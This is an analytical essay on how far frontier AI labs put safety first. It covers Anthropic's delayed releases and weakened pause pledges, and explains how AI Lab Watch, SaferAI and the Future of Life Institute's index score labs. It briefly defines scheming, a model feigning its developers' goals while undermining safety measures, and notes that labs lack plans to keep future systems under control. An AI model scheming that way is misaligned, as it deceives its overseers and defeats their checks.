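Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei recommends that the law require more than 60 days, which shows how much less delay a lab may accept alone than it would accept along with its rivals.

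A slowdown that applied to everyone might help Anthropic. A critic of Amodei's September essay pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Asking rivals to slow down is therefore weak evidence that a leading company puts safety first, much weaker than delaying its own model while they carry on.

### Withheld releases

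Labs also held back finished models in 2026, for several reasons. The clearest example of a model held back for safety is Claude Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said only a closed group of partners would get access, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By late May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), the company thought its safeguards had improved enough to offer models of that level to all customers. It released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June.

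The public therefore waited nine weeks. Anthropic gave up some revenue in that time, but less than the full value of the model, since it could still work with its partners. The announcement also drew a lot of attention to a model that few people could use. The safety motive may still have been real, but the net cost could have been small.

Three days after the June release, Anthropic suspended both models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls (Willison, 2026). The suspension probably cost the company more per day than holding back Mythos Preview had, but it is not evidence of Anthropic's priorities, because the company had to comply.

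Keeping a model for internal use is harder to interpret. Anthropic's August risk report described two such models, one of which was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). A lab that withholds a model from customers loses sales, but letting its own researchers use the model may speed up its capabilities work. Withholding the model protects the public from misuse but does not slow the development of stronger models.

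Anthropic's more recent restrictions go further. Amodei wrote in November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited internal use of one model while it strengthened its controls. The internal limit is rarer, and it is stronger evidence that Anthropic will give something up for safety, because it denied the company's own researchers a better tool.

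Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but says that sometimes it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision. The record from 2026 includes at least some examples of Anthropic doing the right thing at a cost and some of circumstances forcing its decision.

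### Weaker pledges to pause

While accepting these costs, the leading labs also cut back their promises to accept such costs in future. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development at specified levels of danger. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk, and its reviewers share many of its concerns, but the companies' own documents largely support the reviewers' findings.

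Anthropic made the most prominent change. Its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic dropped that requirement in early 2026, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The new policy still calls for delays when the company can't make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it has a lead over competitors.

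OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, ruled out further development of a model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. The 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. It also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had changed, say publicly that it was making an adjustment, and judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully add to the risk.

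In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready. In its 2025 revision, the company said that adopting the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones, because some protections do society little good unless everyone uses them. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The promise wouldn't cover a danger that a rival's product already posed, presumably because stopping would then protect nobody.

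Each of these reasons is a version of the argument that a lab which pauses alone gives up its position without making the world much safer. The argument is strongest for misuse, since a criminal who can't use one company's model can use another's. It is weaker for loss of control, because a lab that doesn't train a dangerous model removes at least one way for a catastrophe to start. If leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says, a promise to pause only while ahead will seldom require a long pause.

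The timing of the changes also matters, because the expected cost of a pledge to pause rises as models approach the threshold. If a pause would cost a lab $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening, the expected cost of the pledge is $100 million. If better models raise the chance to 50%, the expected cost becomes $5 billion. A lab that makes the pledge when the expected cost is $100 million and drops it when the cost reaches $5 billion may never have been willing to pay much for it. The lab's defenders can reply that the benefit of pausing alone fell over the same period, as more competitors caught up.

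Anthropic's six-week delay came after it had weakened its pledge, so a lab with a weaker pledge can still accept a delay for safety. But the delay was voluntary, and nothing obliges Anthropic to delay again when a rival is about to overtake it.

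## Scorecards of practices and written policies: AI Lab Watch and SaferAI

A lab can do or promise many things about catastrophic risk besides pledging to pause. Two scorecards, AI Lab Watch and SaferAI's ratings, have tried to mark many of them and give each lab a percentage. AI Lab Watch covers a wide range of public evidence about what labs are doing, while SaferAI now marks only their published safety frameworks. These percentages are very different from safety shares. A lab that scores 34% got about a third of the marks on a scorecard's list of good practices, which could happen whether it spends 1% or 50% of its research budget on safety.

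### How a scorecard produces a number

The compiler of a scorecard chooses indicators, gives each lab a mark on each one, decides how much each indicator should count, and adds up the results:

score = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Each m is an indicator's mark, from 0 to 100%, and each w is that indicator's weight. The weights add up to 1.

The weights can determine which lab ranks higher. Suppose Lab A scores 80% for its written policy and 20% for its testing, while Lab B scores 40% and 50%. If the two indicators count equally, Lab A leads 50% to 45%. If testing counts for 70% of the total, Lab B leads 47% to 38%.

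The scores depend largely on the choice of indicators. In an earlier scorecard, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence marked companies on 42 policies from a UK government document on frontier AI safety and found that none met more than 82% of them. SaferAI compares companies with practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and its top score is 34%. The scorecards also cover different dates, but a large part of the gap probably comes from SaferAI's stricter standard. The Leverhulme Centre published its spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own marks and see how the totals changed.

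Adding up marks also lets a lab offset a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. If protection against theft counts for 12% of the total, a lab with no protection can still score 88%, even though publishing good reports doesn't make a dangerous model harder to steal. The marks for each category are therefore often more informative than the total.

### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch in the spring of 2024 as an unfunded one-person project. He listed actions that labs could take to reduce extreme risks and scored several labs on them.

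Early readers pointed out problems that would affect almost any scorecard. One criterion gave points for safeguards such as checking customers' identities, which arguably weren't worthwhile for the models of the time, so a lab with a sensible plan to add them later could lose points. Another reader complained that having someone work on supervising very capable AI earned twice as many points as red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws). Red teaming is easier to check, and a lab could describe some of its capabilities work as research on supervision.

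Stein-Perlman rebuilt the AI Lab Watch scorecard from scratch in 2025. The new version has seven categories, which he weighted by their current importance for safety and by how much the available evidence reveals. The table gives the scores as of 13 July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
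| Preventing risks from scheming | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Preventing misuse | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparing for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information about risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
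| **Weighted score** | **100%** | **27%** | **21%** | **17%** | **5%** | **3%** | **3%** | **1%** |

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' goals while undermining their safety measures to gain power. "Extreme security" means protecting models and code even from the world's most capable hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. No lab scored above 12% on scheming, extreme security or misuse prevention, which together make up 45% of the total score. All three categories cover preparation for models more dangerous than those of the time, so the low marks suggest that the labs had done little to prepare, or little that outsiders could see.

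The order of the top three labs doesn't depend much on Stein-Perlman's weights. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would score 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. Moving 11 of the 14 percentage points of weight on safety research to information sharing would put OpenAI slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, but few people would weight the categories that way.

By the time SaferAI's researchers compared the two scorecards, Google DeepMind's score had fallen to 20%. The Future of Life Institute, which uses AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in its own index, dates the scorecard's last update to 15 September 2025. The scores therefore leave out everything the labs did in 2026, including their training pauses and changes to their safety policies.

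### How safety research became a score

The category closest to investment in safety is "Boosting safety research". To score well, a lab should do safety research on extreme risks and publish it so that other companies can use it. It should also help outside researchers by mentoring them and giving them deeper access to its models than ordinary customers get.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists ways that AI companies have supported outside safety research. Anthropic gave a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, employee-level access. It also runs its own fellowship and provides many mentors for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. OpenAI let the public fine-tune some models with reinforcement learning. Meta and DeepSeek published the weights (the numbers that training produces) of their best models, so anyone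 could study them directly. Google DeepMind did this only for a less capable model.

DeepSeek scored 8% in the category, so publishing the weights of its best model can't have earned it more than 8 percentage points. Meta had also published the weights of its best model but scored 28%, probably because it had published more relevant research.

Anthropic's 68% was the highest score in the table. Because the category had a 14% weight, that score contributed 9.5 percentage points to Anthropic's total of 27%, or about a third of it. The category contributed 3.9 points to Meta's total, more than four-fifths of it.

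None of these marks measures how much of a lab's research goes to safety. If Anthropic had doubled its capabilities staff without changing anything else, it would still have scored 68%. The marks also don't closely match the number of safety staff. OpenAI scored much lower than Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although Olson later counted more safety staff at OpenAI than at the other two combined. Part of the reason may be that AI Lab Watch would give few marks to a large team that kept its research private. This is reasonable if the aim is to reward labs for helping the rest of the field, but it makes the category a poor measure of effort.

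### The author's doubts about the numbers

Stein-Perlman wrote on the site that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the marks and weights were largely judgment calls. In the post announcing the rebuilt version, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he said he mostly saw it as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site displayed so many numbers if he didn't feel great about them, Stein-Perlman replied that they were much better than nothing and that more cautious alternatives would convey less.

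Another reader called it silly to base a score on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% meant. Someone who had helped design the site gave a more modest defence of the numbers, saying that they help readers find the categories where labs differ most or do especially badly. The scores are good enough for this. Anthropic scored 68% for safety research and xAI scored 0%, and the difference would still be large enough to be worth reading about if the right marks were 55% and 10%. The total scores don't show how xAI and Microsoft differ, since both got 3%, but xAI earned most of its points for sharing information and Microsoft earned most of its points for safety research.

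### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published its first ratings in October 2024. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said in Chow's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that the ratings were meant to fill a gap until governments did such assessments themselves. Scores ran from 0 to 5, and *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of the system, classes scores above 4 as "strong" risk management.

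SaferAI gave Anthropic the highest score, 2.2, which it called moderate. It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind weak, and Meta and Mistral very weak. xAI got 0 because, according to Campos, it had published almost nothing about risk management. A company with good but secret safety practices would also have scored 0.

The first version of SaferAI's ratings used all public documents, including research papers and reports on particular models. The second uses only safety frameworks, because SaferAI considers them formal commitments to ongoing work, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. The change also stops companies from raising their scores by publishing more.

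The new version has 65 criteria in four parts, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk it will accept and which measurements would show that a model has become too dangerous.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against loss of control, and checks that these work.
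- **Risk governance** covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what the company tells outsiders.

Markers choose from seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. Even Anthropic was far from strong risk management in the results released in July 2025, which Semafor reported in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) then published slightly different scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* and extended the ratings to 12 companies. The last four columns of the table break down their overall scores.

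| Company | July 2025 | Stelling and colleagues | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |

SaferAI changed both the documents and the criteria it used between 2024 and 2025, so Anthropic's scores for the two years aren't comparable. Anthropic's 2024 score of 2.2 out of 5 is equivalent to 44%, which makes the 2025 score look like a decline.

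The scores in the table also predate important changes. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still required the company to pause in some circumstances. Anthropic had dropped that requirement by the time of SaferAI's newest update, which the Future of Life Institute dates to July 2026.

### One criterion from start to finish

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. The definition has to cover every kind of risk in the framework but doesn't need numbers. A company could name an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for biological weapons, or describe a scenario it would not accept.

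Meta got 75% because it listed catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from fraud. xAI was more precise about misuse, naming more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it got 50% because it set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind, which got 10%, referred to "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the phrase and said it didn't set a risk tolerance for misaligned models because its thresholds for them were still exploratory.

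A related criterion is whether a company specifies both the severity of the harm and its probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't give an acceptable probability. It scored 10%, and no company scored higher. The companies also scored close to zero for explaining how they chose their tolerances. When SaferAI combined all the criteria on setting a risk tolerance, Meta's 75% fell to 22% and xAI's 50% fell to 13%.

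Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) shows how SaferAI's marks add up for one of the four parts. Anthropic scored 30% for classifying known risks, 0% for finding unknown risks, and 41% for modelling how risks could lead to harm. With weights of 40%, 20% and 40%, the result is

0.4 × 30% + 0.2 × 0% + 0.4 × 41% = 28%

This part is a quarter of the total, so it adds 7 percentage points to the overall score.

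The same page gives Meta 69% for risk modelling, but Stelling and colleagues gave it 41%. They name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so SaferAI probably marked much the same text more harshly or changed its criteria. At least two researchers reviewed every score, and SaferAI publishes the quotations and reasoning behind each one. Readers can therefore check a disputed mark, but small differences between companies still aren't meaningful. Meta's one-percentage-point lead over Google DeepMind, for example, could easily disappear with different reviewers.

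### What a good policy costs

Google DeepMind could probably raise its mark for risk tolerance from 10% to 75% by adding a page to its framework, without hiring a researcher, delaying a model or buying a chip. Companies can also score higher on many other criteria by making clear promises, which take little effort until the company has to act on them.

This may be why some companies with less advanced models do surprisingly well. The Abu Dhabi company G42 scored 24%, behind only Anthropic and OpenAI, although SaferAI had helped it write its framework and would have known what the graders were looking for. Companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI got the highest mark on 24 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leading labs could learn from these companies, or that these companies can make ambitious promises because they face less pressure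 to carry them out. The second explanation seems especially plausible for promises about extremely dangerous models, which a company far from the frontier may never build.

Some companies don't keep the promises they make. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a report on a model's abilities and tests, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. Grok 4 also exceeded thresholds for cyberattack ability in a draft of the framework. xAI removed those thresholds from the final version, released a month after the model.

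A company can also have better practices than its framework suggests. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that could review safety decisions, but the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The company's mark for advice and challenge to management rightly fell, since readers could no longer tell who did the reviewing, but the councils may have continued to meet as before. Campos said Google did some good safety research but scored poorly because it made few firm commitments.

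Scoring actions as well as promises avoids part of this problem. Testing whether a model helps people make weapons takes staff time and compute, so a high mark from AI Lab Watch for risk assessment is better evidence of effort than a high mark for a policy. The two scorecards differ widely on some companies. Meta has 5% on AI Lab Watch and 21% on SaferAI's, while Google DeepMind has 20% on both. Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap in Meta's scores to its more explicit written commitments and to AI Lab Watch's wider range of evidence, including research.

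Still, neither scorecard records how much a lab spends on capabilities. Suppose two labs each have 50 safety researchers who publish the same papers, run the same tests and follow the same policies. The first has 450 capabilities researchers and the second has 4,950. Both labs would get the same scores, although safety's share of research staff is 10% at the first and 1% at the second.

Anthropic's framework does mention resources. Its Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include making sure that enough resources go to carrying out the policy. Having this officer helped Anthropic score 75% for putting a senior executive in charge of risk, while nine of the 12 companies scored 0%. But a lab can appoint such an officer without telling outsiders what it counts as enough.

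### The case for scoring anyway

Since a good policy takes little money to write, a high score is weak evidence that a lab puts safety first, but a low score is harder to excuse. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would score 51%, compared with a median of 18%. The gap is largest for governance, where the same figures are 75% and 20%, partly because companies can borrow ideas such as risk committees and internal audits from banking and other industries. A lab that won't adopt inexpensive, familiar measures probably won't accept expensive ones either. Labs could reply that firm promises expose them to legal trouble, but that burden, though real, is small for companies of their size.

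The exact wording of frameworks matters more now that California can fine companies for breaking them. A lab that writes "we may" instead of "we will" takes on hardly any obligation. SaferAI gives lower marks for the weaker wording, so its scores are at least a rough guide to what regulators could enforce.

Scoring also helps people notice when a company quietly weakens its promises. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in parts of its framework and dropped a commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The next version kept the threshold but removed the example. SaferAI lowered the relevant marks in both cases, but Google DeepMind's overall score was 20% both in July 2025 and in the later paper, so the total didn't show the change.

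A more ambitious hope is that public scores will make companies compete to be safer. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposed grading frameworks on seven criteria and 21 indicators, with the aim of starting a "race to the top". Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the one-third proposal, endorsed SaferAI's first ratings, arguing that companies shouldn't assess their own safety.

There is little sign of such a race so far. After xAI scored 0 in October 2024, Campos hoped it would publish something within six months, and it had a draft framework by February. But xAI had already promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one, so the rating may have made little difference. None of the five leading labs' overall scores rose between SaferAI's July 2025 release and the later paper. This is not encouraging, although the labs had little time to rewrite their policies and the scores might have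 fallen further without outside scrutiny.

In April 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley compared Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta with a list of high-priority practices for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. According to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the researchers found that the companies followed these practices to varying degrees and needed better documentation and controls, including for managing models after release. This fits SaferAI's results, in which nine of 12 companies scored 10% or less for finding new risks after release.

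A scorecard could also include evidence about budgets, if companies published it. In 2024, a reader suggested that AI Lab Watch add a transparency category that would include whether labs regularly reported how much compute each safety team was allocated and how much it used. Almost no lab would have earned credit for this at the time. Anthropic could now claim partial credit for its 6% figure, though it doesn't give separate figures for each team.

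## The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published the AI Safety Index four times since December 2024. The index draws on both AI Lab Watch and SaferAI, but uses letter grades from a panel of experts instead of their percentages. In the latest edition, from July 2026, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. That grade depends very little on how much safety research a company does and not at all on how much capabilities work it does.

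### How the panel grades a company

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains. Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. They arranged it on grading sheets and sent these to seven outside reviewers, who volunteered, according to the institute. The reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford.

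Reviewers don't mark each indicator. They read the evidence for a whole domain, decide for themselves which indicators matter most, and give each company one letter grade. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with A worth 4.0, B 3.0, C 2.0, D 1.0 and F zero, and a plus or minus changing the value by about 0.3. It averages the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores:

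overall score = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) ÷ 6

Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. The last column of the table shows how much one indicator would count if reviewers weighted all the indicators in a domain equally.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws | 2.8% |
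| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, serious incidents, military use | 1.9% |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | The four parts of SaferAI's ratings, which the institute's reviewers grade themselves | 4.2% |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy, monitoring of internal use, safety research, support for outside researchers | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure and whistleblowing | 4.2% |
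| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, positions on regulation | 1.7% |

The index rounds each overall score down to the nearest letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 therefore counts as a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B− (2.7). In a domain graded by four reviewers, if one raised Anthropic's grade by a full letter, its overall score would rise by 0.04, enough for a B−.

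### The July 2026 results

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
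| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The institute says Anthropic led every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI came first. The top three companies all got a C+ in risk assessment, so the letter grades don't show OpenAI's lead. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* puts OpenAI's score in that domain at 2.54. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests of whether models scheme and whether they can do AI research.

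None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index. These trials measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost none of the companies had an independent review of its safety tests. Existential safety was the weakest domain, and reviewers wrote that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for keeping future systems under control.

### What changed between editions

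The first edition, in December 2024, covered six companies. Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and none of the other four did better than D+, according to IEEE Spectrum's summary, quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The table shows later scores from the July 2025 edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the July 2026 edition.

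| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |
| **Indicators** | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| **Reviewers** | 6 | 8 | 7 |

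OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to cross the grade boundary. The text of the institute's report still lists OpenAI's grade as C+. The other two leading companies' scores also barely moved.

Changes in the panel could easily produce differences of this size. Two of the eight reviewers from December 2025, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, were not on the July 2026 panel, and Trager was new. If four people grade a domain, and a reviewer who would have given a company a B is replaced by one who gives it a D, the company's domain score falls by 0.5 and its overall score by 0.08. The top three companies' overall scores each changed by less than that between the two editions.

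New indicators make some domain grades hard to compare with those in earlier editions. In July 2026 the institute added serious incidents and military use to the current harms domain, and Meta's grade there fell from D+ to D−. One reviewer mentioned a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety, which suggests that the incident indicator contributed. But Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades in that domain rose. The institute could have isolated the effect of the new indicators by also asking reviewers for a grade based only on the old ones.

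In the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute expanded the information sharing domain from six indicators to ten, partly by moving companies' positions on safety laws there from the governance domain. Google DeepMind's grade for information sharing fell from B to C, although the company had answered the survey for the first time. The institute also advised Google DeepMind to lobby less against state safety laws, so the moved indicator may well have lowered the grade.

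DeepSeek's scores are the hardest to explain. They nearly tripled in the second half of 2025 and then fell by more than half, but the company's safety practices are unlikely to have changed that much in a year. In December 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for some practices that Chinese law requires. The institute gave reviewers information about Chinese law again in July 2026, but DeepSeek's grade fell from D to F for risk assessment and from C− to D− for information sharing, even though the indicators in both domains had not changed. A likely explanation is that reviewers judged more harshly.

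New companies had less effect. DeepSeek joined in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. Reviewers grade against fixed descriptions rather than ranking the companies, so a newcomer shouldn't change another company's score. Mistral raised the number of failing companies by one, but it came last, so it didn't cause xAI's fall from fourth place to seventh.

Some changes in grades probably reflect what the companies did. Meta published a more detailed safety framework and answered the survey for the first time, and its grades rose in four domains. xAI stopped answering the survey, and reviewers found serious gaps in its tests, including a lack of data on its models' ability to do AI research.

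### How little of the grade concerns research

Technical safety research is one of four indicators in one of six domains. If reviewers weighted the four equally, it would account for

1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24, or about 4%

of the overall grade. Whistleblowing would account for three times as much, because three of the four governance indicators concern it. Information sharing includes one indicator for answering the institute's survey and another for endorsing a statement against developing superintelligence. Together these would count for 3.3%, nearly as much as all of a company's safety research.

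Under equal weights, raising a company's mark for technical safety research from F to A would add only 0.17 to its overall score. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so it would still come first if it had published no safety research.

The reviewers probably gave research more weight than this. The institute says the top three companies scored above the others in existential safety only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. But even if a reviewer based the whole domain grade on technical safety research, research would make up a sixth of the overall grade, or 17%.

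The grading sheet for the indicator is a count of publications. It starts from AI Lab Watch's list of research that could plausibly help avert large-scale harm from misuse or misaligned models. The institute extended that list from July 2025 to 31 May 2026 and searched for work by DeepSeek, Z.ai, xAI, Alibaba and Mistral. The list includes interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities and methods for supervising very capable models. It excludes capabilities research, papers on factual errors, and the model cards that companies publish with new models.

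| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 2024: 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 2026 figures cover only five months. At that pace, Anthropic would publish about 19 items in all of 2026, nearly the same as in 2025, and Google DeepMind would publish 17, almost twice its 2025 total. But the institute took over the list from AI Lab Watch's author halfway through 2025 and may have included papers he would have left out, which could explain part of the apparent increase.

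The bigger problem is that the sheet, like Delaney and colleagues' list, doesn't include each lab's total number of publications. Google DeepMind's 40 safety publications are probably a much smaller share of its output than Anthropic's 46, because Google DeepMind publishes far more papers.

The Future of Life Institute treats the count as evidence of investment. It wrote in its grading sheet that companies' safety research "reflects a meaningful investment" in understanding risks, and it wanted indicators to reveal differences in "investments and priorities", among other things. Reviewers could also see the companies' survey answers about their safety teams, but only Z.ai had given the number of staff.

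The neighbouring indicator, on support for outside researchers, does include some funding figures. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, and the sheet lists a Google DeepMind safety fund that gives out $5–15 million a year. These sums matter to small research groups, but OpenAI's commitment is 0.15% of what it spent on R&D compute in 2024.

More safety research might not raise a company's grade much, because the grade for existential safety is based on the quality of the company's strategy, from an A for a comprehensive plan with quantitative safeguards to an F for no credible strategy. One reviewer argued that interpretability was inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", so a lab that doubled its interpretability team might not get a higher grade from that reviewer.

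### Low disclosure and low effort

The institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence and that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It can't check companies' claims independently, so it assumes their official reports are true. It also can't assess how much they spend protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

Z.ai is an example of both problems. It told the institute that it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence under control but hadn't published it because the field was still uncertain. It also said it monitored internal use of its models for abnormal behaviour. It still got an F for existential safety. Reviewers had no way to tell how good or detailed the plan was.

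The companies that answer the survey also tend to do better. In both December 2025 and July 2026, the five companies that answered were the top five. Cumming (2025) called their participation "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the December edition. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, and Anthropic came first in July 2025 without answering. But the survey also lets companies describe good practices that reviewers would otherwise miss.

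Answering the survey also earns credit directly. Under equal weights, going from an F to an A on the survey indicator would add 0.07 to a company's overall score. In July 2026, Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

Penalising companies for not disclosing information is fair in the information sharing domain, since outsiders can't check what a company keeps secret. It is less fair in the other domains, where a company may lose marks for good work it hasn't made public. The institute defends its approach by saying it chose indicators with enough public evidence to find meaningful differences. That defence is more convincing for the leading American companies, which publish a lot, than for companies like DeepSeek.

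The evidence sheets can also be wrong. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, but the sheet on voluntary commitments lists implementation as still in progress. The error probably had little effect on the grade, since it concerns one of the ten indicators in its domain. Readers can easily find the error because the institute publishes both the sheets and the survey answers, which is a strength of the index.

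### Judgments that readers can't check

The institute publishes the evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. It also doesn't publish how many reviewers graded each domain or how far apart their grades were. An average of 2.0 could come from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F, which would mean that the reviewers disagreed widely.

The reviewers' published comments show at least some disagreement. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents there. A reader could reasonably find the lack of reports mildly reassuring or meaningless.

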